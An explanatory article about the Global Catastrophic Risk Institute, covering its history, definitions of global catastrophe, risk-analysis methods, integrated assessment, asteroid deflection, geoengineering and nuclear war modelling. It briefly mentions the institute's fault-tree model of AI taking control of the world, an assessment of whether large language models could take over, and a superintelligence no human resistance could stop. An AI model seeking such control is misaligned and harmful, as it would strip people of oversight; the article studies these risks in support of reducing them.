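# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and the small independent think tank

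## What the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute is and the ideas it works with

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a small American nonprofit think tank that studies threats to human civilization, including nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, asteroid collisions and artificial intelligence (AI). Seth Baum, a geographer who first trained as an engineer, and Tony Barrett, a risk analyst, founded it in 2011. Most research on such threats takes them one at a time, but Baum and Barrett wanted to study them together, using the methods that risk analysts apply to more ordinary dangers. Baum still runs the institute from New York. Barrett later took a post in the US government and stayed on as an unpaid adviser, so GCRI's *People* lists only Baum on the leadership team.

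The field was young when they entered it. In a review of the essay collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2009) pointed out that each threat had its own specialists, who mostly worked apart. The collection brought 25 authors together to change that, and Baum thought a field of study was emerging from it. Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) report in *The state of global catastrophic risk research* that the literature has since grown considerably. GCRI's main activities, according to Baum, include research, outreach to decision-makers and support for other people in the field.

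### How it began

The founders met in December 2010 in Salt Lake City, at the annual meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, the leading academic and professional society for the study of risk. Baum, then a doctoral student at Pennsylvania State University, chaired a session on methods for assessing global catastrophic risk, and Vanessa Schweizer, a climate researcher, chaired another on climate change. The program in GCRI's *SRA 2010 Annual Meeting* shows how unsettled the methods were. The economist Robin Hanson proposed selling tickets to a disaster refuge and using their price to estimate the odds of catastrophe. James Scouras, a nuclear security analyst, wanted to estimate the risk of nuclear war by combining historical cases, expert judgment, probabilistic models and the analysis of complex systems.

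Schweizer knew Barrett from a doctoral program in engineering and public policy at Carnegie Mellon University, and introduced him to Baum. Baum writes in *Tony Barrett Moves to Senior Advisor* that the idea for an institute came out of a conversation at that meeting. He and Barrett launched it the following year.

In between, they looked at existing organizations. In *Meet The Team Tuesdays*, Baum recalls finding many that worked on some aspect of global catastrophe and none that covered the whole range. This slightly overstates the gap, because the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, to which both editors of the 2008 collection belonged, already worked across many risks. When a reader of an online forum asked why he had not joined an existing institute, Baum (2015) made the narrower and more defensible claim that none worked across all the risks with rigorous methods of risk analysis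 and management.

Barrett supplied much of that method. He had worked on energy and the environment, then on terrorist attacks with weapons of mass effect, and he lived in Washington, near the government officials and think tanks that deal with such questions. He told Baum that he asked the standard risk-analysis questions about nuclear war: what could go wrong, how likely it is, what people can do about it, and what the tradeoffs are.

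Baum had degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering before he took a doctorate in geography. His dissertation, on climate economics, was about discounting, the practice of giving a benefit or harm less weight because it is far away in time or, in Baum's version, in space. The more steeply someone discounts, the less reason they have to care what a catastrophe would do to people a thousand years from now, so the dissertation was closely related to the study of global catastrophe. He then held a postdoctoral fellowship in a psychology department at Columbia University, at a center that studies environmental decisions.

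The institute's founders kept their other work at first. They presented a joint paper at the December 2011 meeting of the Society for Risk Analysis, and the program in GCRI's *SRA 2011 Annual Meeting* lists their affiliations as Penn State and ABS Consulting.

### Global catastrophe and existential catastrophe

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that would do severe, possibly permanent, harm to human civilization worldwide. Authors disagree about how severe the harm must be. One requires the death of a quarter of the human population. According to Baum's review of the 2008 collection, its editors set the minimum at roughly 10 million deaths or $10 trillion in damage. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (Baum and Barrett, 2018) gives the same book's minimum as a range starting at 10,000 deaths.

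Baum and Barrett consider all these numbers arbitrary. They find more meaning in the definition Baum and Itsuki Handoh worked out in 2014, in which a global catastrophe is an event that exceeds the resilience of the global human system and leaves it in a significantly worse state. The level of harm at which this happens is called the global catastrophe threshold, and nobody knows where it lies. By this definition, the Second World War probably wasn't a global catastrophe, since the world's population and economy recovered and went on growing, though it easily meets a test of 10 million deaths.

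The related term "existential risk" has two common meanings, according to *A Conversation with Seth Baum on October 2, 2013* (2013), notes by the charity evaluator GiveWell. Some people use it only for the risk of human extinction. The philosopher Nick Bostrom also includes events that humans survive but that permanently reduce what they and their descendants could achieve. Many writers treat global catastrophic risk as the broader category. In EA Forum's *Global catastrophic risk*, for instance, the term covers every existential risk as well as lesser disasters, such as a pandemic that kills hundreds of millions of people.

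GCRI's usage is closer to Bostrom's. Baum acknowledged that the institute's term often caused confusion, and explained that GCRI concentrates on catastrophes that could do "major permanent harm". In *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks*, Baum (2019) later defined global catastrophe as the collapse of modern global civilization. This definition includes extinction, as well as a collapse that left many survivors, whether or not anyone could show beforehand that it would last. Baum and Barrett also object to the word "existential" because a species that survives with poorer prospects still exists.

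The philosopher Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that the difference between killing 99% of humanity and killing everyone is far greater than the difference between killing 99% and killing no one. Baum and Barrett reply that this assumes the remaining 1% would soon rebuild. After a global catastrophe, they write, humanity might die out, recover, or live on in a diminished state until the Sun makes the Earth uninhabitable in about a billion years. Such a permanent collapse would be nearly as great a loss as extinction.

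The dispute depends on how likely the survivors of the 99% disaster would be to recover, as some invented numbers illustrate. If they had an even chance of recovering fully, and would otherwise never recover, the disaster would carry about half the expected long-term loss of extinction, too much to put it in a different category. If their chance of recovering were 99%, it would carry about a hundredth of that loss, and Parfit's gap would mostly remain. No one has a good estimate of that chance, and Baum and Barrett themselves call the aftermath of catastrophe the largest area of uncertainty in the subject. Their reply is a good argument against being confident that survivors would recover, but it gives no reason to be confident that they wouldn't.

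All of this assumes that lives in the distant future count as much as lives now. Baum and Barrett openly adopt that assumption and acknowledge that it has critics. They add that even people who discount the future heavily can have reason to care about the risk, particularly if their own decisions affect it.

### Probability times severity

Risk analysts generally define the size of a risk as a product:

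risk = probability × severity

If a chemical plant has a 1-in-100 chance each year of an accident that would kill 1,000 people, its expected toll is 0.01 × 1,000, or 10 deaths a year. If a global catastrophe has a 1-in-100,000 chance each year and would kill a billion people, its expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year, a thousand times the plant's, although most people would live their whole lives without seeing it happen. That figure leaves out everyone who would have been born afterward, and in Baum and Barrett's view those people make up most of the loss.

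The inputs to this multiplication are hard to estimate. Analysts can count car crashes, but modern global civilization has never collapsed, so there is no frequency to look up. The lack of a past collapse is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because if an earlier catastrophe had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to notice. Researchers call this the observation selection effect. If the 1-in-100,000 figure might be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the expected toll could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 deaths a year.

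GCRI uses indirect evidence in place of frequencies. This includes the physics of asteroid impacts, expert opinion and near misses like the Cuban missile crisis. Near misses help in estimating how often the world gets partway to disaster, but they are much less useful for estimating how often it would go the rest of the way.

Baum does not think every decision needs this treatment. A person leaving a room can switch off the light without calculating anything, and this very slightly reduces the risk from climate change. Calculation becomes hard to avoid when a measure lowers one risk and raises another. Nuclear power plants, for example, reduce greenhouse gas emissions but can help nuclear weapons to spread. In GCRI's *The Role of Risk and Decision Analysis in Global Catastrophic Risk Reduction*, Baum calls the value of the whole approach "somewhat controversial in our own minds", because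 good analysis takes a lot of time and decision-makers may not use it.

### How a fault tree works

One of the institute's tools is the fault tree, a diagram that traces a failure back to the combinations of events and conditions that would produce it.

Suppose a traveler sets one alarm on her phone and another on a bedside clock, but neither goes off and she misses her morning train. Both alarms had to fail for this to happen, so an AND gate at the top of the tree joins "phone alarm fails" and "clock alarm fails". The phone alarm fails if either the battery runs out overnight or she has muted the sound, so an OR gate joins those two events underneath "phone alarm fails".

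Suppose that the battery runs out on 2% of nights, that she leaves the phone muted on 3%, and that the clock fails on 10%, all independently. The phone alarm works only if neither of its faults occurs, so its chance of failing is 1 − (0.98 × 0.97), or about 4.9%. The AND gate multiplies this by the clock's chance of failing, and 0.049 × 0.10 is about 0.005, or one night in 200. The tree also shows how much each improvement would reduce the risk. A clock that failed on only 1% of nights would cut the total risk to a tenth, while never muting the phone would cut it by about 60%.

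This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, which they may not be. If the clock runs on mains electricity and the phone charges from the same socket, one power cut can stop both, and multiplying their separate probabilities of failure then understates the risk. The same problem arises with global catastrophes, where there is usually no record of how often each fault occurs. Baum and Barrett have used a fault tree to study the possibility that AI takes control of the world, and they say that much of its value lies in making the analyst lay out the assumptions and see how each one affects the risk. That seems right, since a tree can help show where a safeguard would be useful even when its estimate of the overall probability is unreliable.

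### AGI and superintelligence

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can reason about many different kinds of subjects. Its opposite is narrow AI, such as Baum and Barrett's example of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could do nothing except play chess. They wrote that most existing AI was narrow. The two have since become much harder to tell apart, because a single large language model can discuss law, write software and translate poetry.

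Superintelligence is AI much more intelligent than humans. AGI is defined by the breadth of its reasoning, so an AGI could in principle reason about everything an ordinary person can without being any more intelligent. Baum and Barrett expect a superintelligence would probably be general too. They also point out that its actions could harm humans even if it were not conscious and had no intentions toward them.

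### An independent think tank and a university center

A think tank studies questions of public policy and tries to get its findings to policymakers. RAND, one of the first, works on a wide range of policy questions, often for the US government. Barrett spent a year there on a fellowship soon after he co-founded GCRI. GCRI describes itself as a bridge between scholarship and professional practice in government and industry, but it leans toward scholarship and publishes mainly in academic journals. Baum accepts the extra effort and delay because, in his experience, journals nearly always improve the work, and they also help its reputation.

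A university center is a research center that is legally part of a university. The best-known examples in this field are the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Humanity Institute, which belonged to Oxford until it closed in 2024. The university typically employs the staff, administers the grants and provides the rooms. The center also benefits from the university's name. GiveWell's notes from 2013 describe the founders of the Cambridge center using "the Cambridge brand" to bring important people together.

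An independent institute has to find all of this for itself or do without. GCRI has no office, which Baum said "really lowers costs". It also has no charitable status of its own. It is independent in the sense that it is outside any university, but legally it is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a fiscal sponsor, meaning a registered charity that takes in and administers money for projects that have not set up as charities themselves. Donors can therefore deduct their gifts to GCRI from their taxable income.

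The founders chose this arrangement partly because of how universities reward researchers. Baum argues that universities push them to publish as much as possible, which leaves little time for talking to anyone who might use the results. He also admits that the arrangement did not work out as planned. Much of GCRI's funding was strictly for research, so the institute did less outreach than it could have. Staying outside a university freed GCRI from pressure from an employer but not from funders, whose pressure may well be felt more by an organization with no parent institution to fall back on.

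### Timeline

Baum (2026) lists GCRI's research by year, and with the founding it gives this short chronology:

- December 2010: Baum and Barrett meet in Salt Lake City.
- 2011: They launch GCRI.
- 2015: The institute makes integrated assessment, the study of all the risks in one framework, its main project.
- 2017: Barrett and Baum publish their model of AI takeover, and GCRI issues its first survey of AGI projects.
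- 2018: GCRI publishes models of the probability and the impacts of nuclear war.
- 2024: Baum publishes an assessment of whether large language models could take over the world.
- August 2026: GCRI releases a report on how militaries affect global catastrophic risk.

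## Integrated assessment of catastrophic risks

GCRI started its integrated assessment project to compare ways of reducing different catastrophic risks. A government with a billion dollars to spend on preventing disasters, for example, might ask whether vaccines or asteroid telescopes would do more good. Pandemic experts can describe what the vaccines would achieve, and astronomers can do the same for the telescopes, but neither group can compare the two. In an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Baum (2015) introduced the project as GCRI's new flagship, a single study of all the global catastrophic risks that would look for the best ways to reduce them. GCRI's *Cross-Risk Evaluation & Prioritization* also recommends this kind of study for risk-risk tradeoffs, in which a measure lowers one risk and raises another.

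### From a list of risks to a choice of measures

Baum and Barrett build the method on four questions: what are the risks, how big are they, what actions can reduce them, and by how much?

Baum and Barrett sort catastrophic risks into environmental change (climate change, loss of biodiversity), technology disasters (AI, biotechnology, geoengineering), large-scale violence (nuclear and biological war, bioterrorism) and natural disasters (pandemics, asteroids, solar storms). This grouping is useful because one measure often works against several risks in the same group. Clean energy and a shift away from meat slow both climate change and the loss of species, and better relations between rival states make every kind of war less likely. The grouping helps less with technology and natural disasters. Designing an AI system safely does not make a virus laboratory safer, and a rocket that deflects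 an asteroid does not protect against a solar storm.

The analyst then estimates the probability and severity of each risk. This is hard even for asteroids, where scientists know the physics, have a record of past impacts and have surveyed the sky. Baum and Barrett describe a 2016 study by Reinhardt and colleagues that accounted for an asteroid's size, speed, angle and density, and for the density of the ground it hits. Earlier studies had found that only asteroids at least a kilometer across could cause a cataclysm. Reinhardt and colleagues set the cutoff at 200 megatons of energy and found that a 300-meter asteroid could reach it. They concluded that most of the risk came from asteroids between 300 meters and a kilometer across.

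A figure in megatons doesn't establish how severe the harm would be, though, because nobody knows what such an explosion would do to civilization. In *Uncertain human consequences in asteroid risk analysis and the global catastrophe threshold*, Baum (2018) surveyed the asteroid literature and found that researchers had concentrated on the physical and environmental effects. They had left out some human consequences, including the possibility that a government mistakes an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack.

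That last example shows why the method includes a map of how the risks interact. One catastrophe can cause another or leave people less able to survive it, and a measure against one can affect several more. Because a list that treats each risk alone would miss these connections, Baum and Barrett revise their questions to ask about systems of risks and suites of actions.

Finally, the analyst judges each measure by what it does to the total, per dollar spent:

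cost-effectiveness = (P without the measure − P with the measure) × X ÷ cost

P is the probability of a global catastrophe of any kind, and X is its severity. Estimates of X vary enormously, and Baum and Barrett think it could be infinite, but they treat X as the same for every option, so it cancels when an analyst compares them. They acknowledge that this treatment is a simplification, since some global catastrophes are worse than others, and that it is debatable whether an infinite X cancels.

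Choosing actions on a limited budget is what mathematicians call a knapsack problem, in which the goal is to find the most valuable set of items that fits in a bag. Several small items may be worth more than one large item that takes up the same space. Baum and Barrett also want researchers to talk to the people who would have to act. If an agency has no power to take an action, the analyst drops that action from the list. If the agency could act but is reluctant, the analyst counts the effort of persuading it as part of the cost.

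### Adding up a measure's effects

When the catastrophes differ in severity, the effect of a measure is a sum over all the risks it touches:

net change in risk = Σ (change in the probability of risk j × severity of risk j)

A negative total means the measure makes the world safer. Suppose a treaty lowers the yearly probability of a war that would kill a billion people by 10 in a million, and does nothing else. The sum then has a single term, and the treaty saves an expected 10,000 lives a year.

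The formula leaves out a lot when one catastrophe can trigger another. If such a war had a one-in-five chance of setting off an equally deadly pandemic, the treaty would also lower the probability of the pandemic by 2 in a million and save another 2,000 expected lives a year, which an analyst who looked only at the treaty's direct effect on war would miss. Once someone notices the connection, this error is easy to correct by adding a term for the pandemic. Two disasters that do more harm together than they would separately are harder to deal with, because the combination needs its own term and severity. The formula also holds severity fixed, although some measures, such as food stockpiles, make a disaster less deadly without making it less likely.

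*Value of GCR Information* (Barrett, 2017) gives the corresponding formula for the total probability of catastrophe. If the risks are independent, the total is 1 minus the product of the probabilities of avoiding each one. When the risks are small, this is close to the sum of their probabilities. For two independent risks of 1 in 1,000 each, the exact answer is 0.001999 and the sum is 0.002. The chance that both events occur therefore hardly affects the total when they are rare and independent, but dependence between them can change it a great deal. Barrett notes that an analyst could add branches for combinations, such as an asteroid impact that starts a nuclear war, but that many interactions would remain outside any model.

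### Nuclear explosives and asteroids

GCRI's most detailed study of a single tradeoff is *Risk-Risk Tradeoff Analysis of Nuclear Explosives for Asteroid Deflection* (Baum, 2019). Baum asked whether a program to deflect an approaching asteroid with a nuclear explosion would prevent more harm than it caused, since keeping nuclear explosives for use in space might make nuclear war or other violent conflict more likely.

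He found the asteroid side easier to analyze. Governments could also deflect an asteroid in other ways, such as crashing a spacecraft into it. If they develop those methods too, they may need nuclear explosives only for the largest asteroids and the ones discovered at the last minute. The benefit of a nuclear program is therefore protection against very rare, very severe collisions.

Baum could not determine whether a program that helped keep nuclear weapons in existence would raise or lower the total harm from war. Nuclear weapons make a major war more destructive, but they may also deter countries from starting one. The same difficulty arises outside asteroid policy. According to *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, from the Applied Physics Laboratory at Johns Hopkins, analysts often do not know whether even familiar proposals, such as cutting nuclear arsenals, would do more good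 than harm.

As an invented example, suppose that a deflection program cuts the yearly chance of an asteroid catastrophe by 1 in 2 million but raises the yearly chance of a major war by 1 in a million. If either would kill a billion people, the program prevents an expected 500 deaths a year from asteroids and causes an expected 1,000 from war. Total risk rises by 500 expected deaths a year, even though the program works as intended. It would break even if the asteroid catastrophe were twice as severe as the war, or if the added chance of war were half as large.

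Barrett's 2017 paper gives rough estimates to compare with these numbers. He put the yearly chance of a large, bright, undiscovered asteroid hitting the Earth at about 5 in 10 million, so the program in the example would have to remove nearly all of that risk. His most likely value for the yearly chance of nuclear war was 1 in 10,000. An increase of 1 in a million would raise that by only 1%, and no one can estimate it precisely enough to detect such a change. But Barrett also included dark comets, which astronomers may not see until they are already on their way, and his estimates of that risk average roughly 8 in a million. If nuclear explosives could stop even a quarter of these comets, total risk in the example would fall.

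In GCRI's summary of the asteroid paper, Baum judges that nuclear deflection would tend to increase risk overall, but says he has low confidence in this. A tentative judgment seems about as much as the evidence allows, given how little anyone knows about the risk of conflict. The analysis is still useful because it shows that more research on asteroids would not settle the question.

A few years earlier, in *Should Nuclear Devices Be Used to Stop Asteroids?*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Baum wrote that keeping a stockpile for asteroids is incompatible with the campaign to ban nuclear weapons, unless the ban exempts peaceful devices. Testing is another obstacle. According to *Nuclear Devices for Planetary Defense* (2020), engineers would need to test a complete system well before any emergency, because the device might spend years in space before it had to work. Yet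 Palmer (2025) writes that such a test would violate the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 and that a failed launch could scatter radioactive material in the atmosphere. Governments might therefore have to break the treaty to get a program they can rely on.

Baum reached more definite results in a follow-up GCRI study, *Accounting for Violent Conflict Risk in Planetary Defense Decisions*. He reports that a deflection program would interfere with nuclear disarmament only in some future decade when countries had far fewer weapons than now. A government could also mistake an asteroid explosion for an attack and retaliate. Baum found seven past events that could have led to this, including a 2018 explosion above the Bering Sea that released 173 kilotons of energy, about ten times as much as the Hiroshima bomb. Astronomers can reduce this danger by warning military and political leaders when they detect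 an incoming object. Such warnings could lower the risk of nuclear war without increasing the risk from asteroids, so the case for them does not depend on resolving the uncertainty that prevents a verdict on nuclear deflection.

### What it is worth to know more

Because so many of the numbers are uncertain, a funder has to decide how much to spend on research before acting. Barrett's 2017 paper offers a way to calculate that amount. Decision analysts value information by whether it could lead to a better choice. The value of perfect information, which would remove all uncertainty, gives them an upper limit on what research is worth.

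Analysts usually express this value in money, which means putting a price on lives. Barrett avoided doing so because published estimates of the value of preventing a global catastrophe run from $10 billion to infinity. He compared options by how much they reduce the probability of catastrophe per dollar. Research is then worth paying for until its cost brings the whole package, research included, down to the rate the funder could have had without it. In symbols, the most a funder should pay is

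w = c₁ × (r₂ ÷ r₁) − c₂

averaged over all the things the research might reveal. Here c₁ and r₁ are the cost and risk reduction of the measure that looks best before the research, and c₂ and r₂ are those of the measure that looks best afterward.

Suppose measure A costs $100 million and cuts the yearly probability of catastrophe by 1 in a million. Measure B costs the same and has a one-in-four chance of cutting the probability by 3 in a million, but otherwise does nothing. On average B achieves 0.75 in a million, so a funder who knows only this will choose A. Research showing that B works would be worth $200 million, because the funder could spend that much on the research and $100 million on B and still get the same reduction per dollar as from A. Research showing that B fails would be worth nothing, because the funder would choose A anyway. Since B has a one-in-four chance of working, the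 research is worth $50 million on average.

Barrett then tried the method on a simplified model of the risks from bright asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war. The funder could pay $7.5 billion for 30 years of asteroid tracking and deflection, or buy a year's supply of food for all 7 billion people then alive. At 70 cents per person per day, the food would cost $1.8 trillion. Barrett assumed that tracking would cut the risk from bright asteroids by between 10% and 90%, and that food would cut all three risks by amounts in the same range. A computer drew values for the uncertain quantities 10,000 times and calculated the results.

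| | Nuclear war left out | Nuclear war included |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that tracking is the better buy | 99.9% | 20% |
| Chance that food is the better buy | 0.1% | 80% |
| Value of perfect information | $400 million | $2 billion |

An asteroid specialist comparing the two measures would almost always choose tracking, but adding nuclear war to the model usually makes food the better choice. This reversal is probably GCRI's best argument for studying the risks together. The argument does not depend on the exact numbers, because anyone who counts only one risk will undervalue a measure that works against many.

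The result for food depends on the model's assumptions. With the averages in Barrett's model, tracking would again be the better option if the yearly chance of a catastrophic nuclear war were below roughly 1.3 in 10,000, which is well inside the range he considered. He also counted the stockpile's full purchase price, although he notes that people could eat the food as it neared its expiry date and replace it, so the true cost might be much lower. And he assumed unlimited budgets, which matters when one of the options costs $1.8 trillion. Barrett called the model notional and meant it only to illustrate the method, so it would be a mistake to cite its $2 billion figure as an estimate of what research on these risks is worth.

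### When one catastrophe sets off another

Barrett mostly assumed that the risks were independent. *Double Catastrophe* (Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra, 2013) had already examined a case where that assumption fails badly, involving stratospheric aerosol injection. In this form of geoengineering, aircraft or other devices put fine particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect sunlight and cool the Earth. It is attractive because it could cost as little as several billion dollars a year and would take about ten years to develop and deploy.

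In the scenario, greenhouse gases warm the planet until governments turn to geoengineering and inject particles into the stratosphere, perhaps after a run of extreme weather or because scientists expect an ice sheet to collapse. The injections hold temperatures down while greenhouse gases continue to build up. Then a pandemic, a nuclear war or some other catastrophe destroys society's ability to continue the injections. The particles fall out within about five years, and temperatures rise toward the level they would have reached without geoengineering. They rise by around 2°C per decade, ten times the rate of warming when the paper appeared. The survivors of the first catastrophe would have to live through a second, and Baum and colleagues consider human extinction a plausible worst case.

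The collapse matters to the argument because a functioning society would have every reason to continue the injections. Earlier economic studies counted a sudden stop as a cost of geoengineering but did not explain why anyone would let it happen.

In terms of the net-risk formula, geoengineering could make the outcome of a pandemic worse without making a pandemic more likely, so an analyst who counted only changes in the probability of each catastrophe would record no effect on pandemic risk. Suppose the yearly chance of a pandemic severe enough to bring down civilization is 1 in 10,000, and survivors would fail to rebuild in 20% of cases normally but in 60% if the climate were also warming by 2°C per decade. Geoengineering would then raise the yearly chance of permanent collapse from 20 in a million to 60 in a million. To be worthwhile, it would have to reduce the yearly chance of permanent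 collapse from climate change itself by more than 40 in a million.

Baum and colleagues propose that society should use geoengineering if a global catastrophe is more likely from climate change alone than from the double catastrophe. They do not estimate either probability, so governments would need to compare the two before they could apply the rule. Interactions between risks can also reduce harm, as when a nuclear winter occurs during intense global warming and the two partly cancel out.

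Later researchers have not settled the question. Tang and Kemp (2021), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, asked whether large-scale solar geoengineering could be more dangerous than climate change. According to *Economic assessment of SRM under sociopolitical and geophysical tipping dynamics* (2026), there is still debate about how serious and manageable the effects of abruptly stopping geoengineering would be. In Scientific American's *When Global Catastrophes Collide*, Baum called it a major mistake to study such catastrophes in isolation. The scenario supports his view in the case of geoengineering, because a climate scientist cannot judge whether a proposal is safe without some idea of how likely a war or pandemic is.

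### Food and refuges

Some measures help whatever the disaster turns out to be, as the food did in Barrett's model. Analysts can assess these more easily because they have less need to know which risk is larger. Baum and Barrett therefore emphasize societal resilience, the ability to withstand a catastrophe and recover from it. They think it would help against nearly every risk except those that would kill everyone immediately, such as a physics experiment that destroyed the Earth or a superintelligence that no human resistance could stop.

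One approach is to keep civilization running during the disaster. Factories and shops with spare stock can cope when shipping stops, and engineers can strengthen the large transformers that electricity networks depend on. If civilization fails anyway, survivors will need to feed themselves locally. Nuclear war, a large volcanic eruption and an asteroid impact could each fill the sky with particles that block sunlight, so a way to produce food in the dark and cold would be useful after any of them. Barrett cites an estimate that the world's grain stocks would last about two months, whereas such a crisis might require several years' supply.

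GCRI's work on the subject includes a 2015 paper on feeding people after a catastrophe devastates world food production, and another on isolated refuges (Baum, 2026). Such a refuge would have to function without help from the surface, provide its own food and get rid of its waste heat underground. In a 2023 paper, Baum argued that China and Western Australia had in effect served as refuges during two years of COVID-19, which showed that a refuge can protect a whole population from a pandemic. Those cases are evidence only about infectious disease. A closed border gives little protection when harvests fail worldwide, so planning how to feed people is the more general of the two measures.

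Other researchers have since taken GCRI's food work further. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* describes studies of seaweed farming, greenhouses, moving crops to regions where they could still grow, and protein from microbes grown in tanks. Much of this research comes from the nonprofit Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED).

### The threshold and the case of climate change

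An assessment of global catastrophic risks also has to decide which risks to include, and climate change is the most disputed case. In *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk*, Baum (2024) defined an event as a global catastrophic risk if there is some chance that its severity would exceed the threshold for global catastrophe. Since nearly anything has some tiny chance of doing so, Baum added that the probability must be large enough to matter in practice.

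Uncertainty therefore usually strengthens the case for including a risk. For example, on an invented scale where the threshold is 100, two risks could both have an expected severity of 50, with severity following a bell curve. The risk with a standard deviation of 10 would have about a 3 in 10 million chance of passing the threshold, while the risk with a standard deviation of 30 would have about a 5% chance. In Baum's view, uncertainty about the effects of climate change is thus a reason to count it as a catastrophic risk rather than exclude it, and the burden of proof is on those who would rule it out.

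Baum used this argument against the philosopher Toby Ord, who defined an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential." Ord found it hard to see how heat stress could cause one, because people could survive in some coastal and high-altitude areas even with 20°C of warming. Baum agreed that they might, but objected that under Ord's wording any remaining chance of a good future, however small, is enough to exclude a risk, so uncertainty always counts in favor of excluding it. Baum reads the definition very literally, but his point about which way uncertainty should count is sound.

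Baum also compared climate change with nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and ruins harvests. Researchers generally accept nuclear winter as a global catastrophic risk, and he found that the case for including climate change is no more speculative. Extreme heat is one source of uncertainty about climate change, but much of the uncertainty comes from moderate warming, where the outcome depends on how complex systems interact. The comparison could also mean that researchers have been too confident about nuclear winter.

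The argument is useful for deciding whether a risk belongs on the list, but less useful for deciding how much attention it deserves. A wide range of possible severities may reflect real danger or only a lack of research, and further study could narrow the range toward either higher or lower severity. In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) likewise found ample reason to suspect that climate change could cause a global catastrophe and called the subject "dangerously underexplored".

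A sharp threshold also fits awkwardly with Baum and Barrett's own ethics. They ask whether it is better to save one life for certain or to have a one-in-ten-billion chance of preventing human extinction. Anyone who counts only events above the threshold must choose the chance of preventing extinction. Baum and Barrett leave the question open because even a single death might have effects that last into the distant future.

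### Specialists and the wider view

There is a good case for working on one risk at a time. Every number in an integrated assessment has to come from someone who understands the particular risk, whether asteroids, viruses or missiles, and the assessment will be no better than its weakest estimates. Many of the measures are also specific to one risk, as Baum and Barrett accept for asteroid deflection and the safe design of particular technologies. Specialists also have someone to advise, since Barrett acknowledges that agencies such as NASA are responsible for particular hazards, while no single, well-funded body exists to reduce all catastrophic risk. A ranking of every risk therefore has no obvious recipient, and funders have tended to prefer work on a single risk.

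GCRI accepts that specialized work is necessary but replies that there is already much more of it than of work that spans several risks. Baum recalls going from a planetary defense conference in 2019, where people treated him as an expert on nuclear weapons, to a meeting on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, where people treated him as an expert on planetary defense. The two communities rarely met, although each had knowledge the other needed.

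Barrett answers the objection that an integrated assessment would have no recipient by pointing out that a credible comparison could still influence many separate decisions. An agency could move money out of a program that achieved little, and a researcher could choose a more useful subject.

GCRI's case for integrated assessment is strongest for measures that greatly affect more than one risk, such as geoengineering and nuclear deflection. A better asteroid telescope hardly affects other risks, apart from helping militaries identify asteroids correctly, so specialists can judge most of its value without an integrated assessment. For AI, the stakes could be very high. Baum and Barrett observe that a safe superintelligence might prevent many other catastrophes, so the decision whether to launch one would depend partly on how dangerous the world would be without it. If that is right, getting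 the decision right requires studying both the dangers of AI and the dangers it might remove.

### How much of the assessment exists

GCRI never completed the full assessment. The project aimed to assess the total risk and identify its most worrying aspects, according to *Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk and AI with Seth Baum*, a talk announcement from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Baum and Barrett described what they had by 2017 as a concept and some initial work. In *Global Catastrophes* (2018), they still proposed integrated assessment as a research agenda.

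Barrett had sensibly suggested that analysts begin an integrated assessment with a broad, shallow model of all the risks and measures, using only rough ranges, and then add detail wherever better information was worth the most. His own model covers bright asteroids, dark comets and nuclear war, with two measures against them. He knew of only one earlier attempt to compare measures numerically across a broad range of catastrophic risks, a 2006 study by Leggett, and thought it had left out some important risks and measures.

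After that, GCRI mostly produced separate studies. Its list of cross-risk work includes the asteroid and geoengineering papers, a 2018 evaluation of advanced nanotechnology and a 2023 report by Rumtin Sepasspour on policies that cover all hazards. The institute also built models of nuclear war and AI takeover that could have supplied parts of the larger model. The August 2026 report on militaries is another separate study, in which Baum and four colleagues trace how one kind of institution affects many risks through weapons, technology research, environmental damage and disaster response. No work on the cross-risk list quantifies the total risk or ranks all the main measures for reducing it.

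## Estimating the probability and harm of nuclear war

Any comparison of catastrophic risks needs a figure for nuclear war, but few people have tried to produce one. GCRI has tried twice. In 2013, its researchers analyzed a single route to war between two countries and produced a very wide range of estimates. In 2018, they tried to cover every route and the harm a war would cause, but decided they didn't know enough to give any numbers.

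### From a false alarm to a launch

*Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) examines how the United States or Russia might start a nuclear war by mistake. An inadvertent war begins when one country wrongly concludes that the other has attacked it and launches missiles in what it believes is retaliation. This differs from an accidental or unauthorized launch, which happens without an order from the leadership, and from a deliberate first strike, in which leaders act on correct information. The danger arises because both countries can launch before incoming warheads arrive, and leaders who wait to be sure may lose the chance to order a coordinated response.

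The paper follows the steps of the American warning system and assumes the Russian one works in roughly the same way. When one kind of sensor, such as a satellite that looks for hot missile exhaust, picks up a possible attack, the operators hold a Missile Display Conference and investigate. If a second kind of sensor, such as radar, confirms the signal, they hold a Threat Assessment Conference. If they are then highly confident that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference to brief the president, who decides whether to launch.

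In calm times, the fault tree requires all three of these events: a false alarm that reaches a threat conference, its promotion to an attack conference, and a decision to launch. In a crisis there is another path, because operators who already have reason to expect an attack can take an alarm from a single sensor as evidence of one if nobody explains it in time.

How often that happens depends on how long leaders have to decide. If operators take y minutes on average to explain an alarm and leaders have w minutes, the chance that the alarm is still unexplained at the deadline is

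p = e^(−w/y)

The paper's central value for y is 3.5 minutes. If an alarm during a crisis seemed to show a land-based missile, Russian leaders would have about 16 minutes to decide, so about 1% of alarms would still be unexplained by then. If it seemed to show a missile from a submarine near the coast, they would have almost no time, so nearly every alarm would be unexplained when they had to decide.

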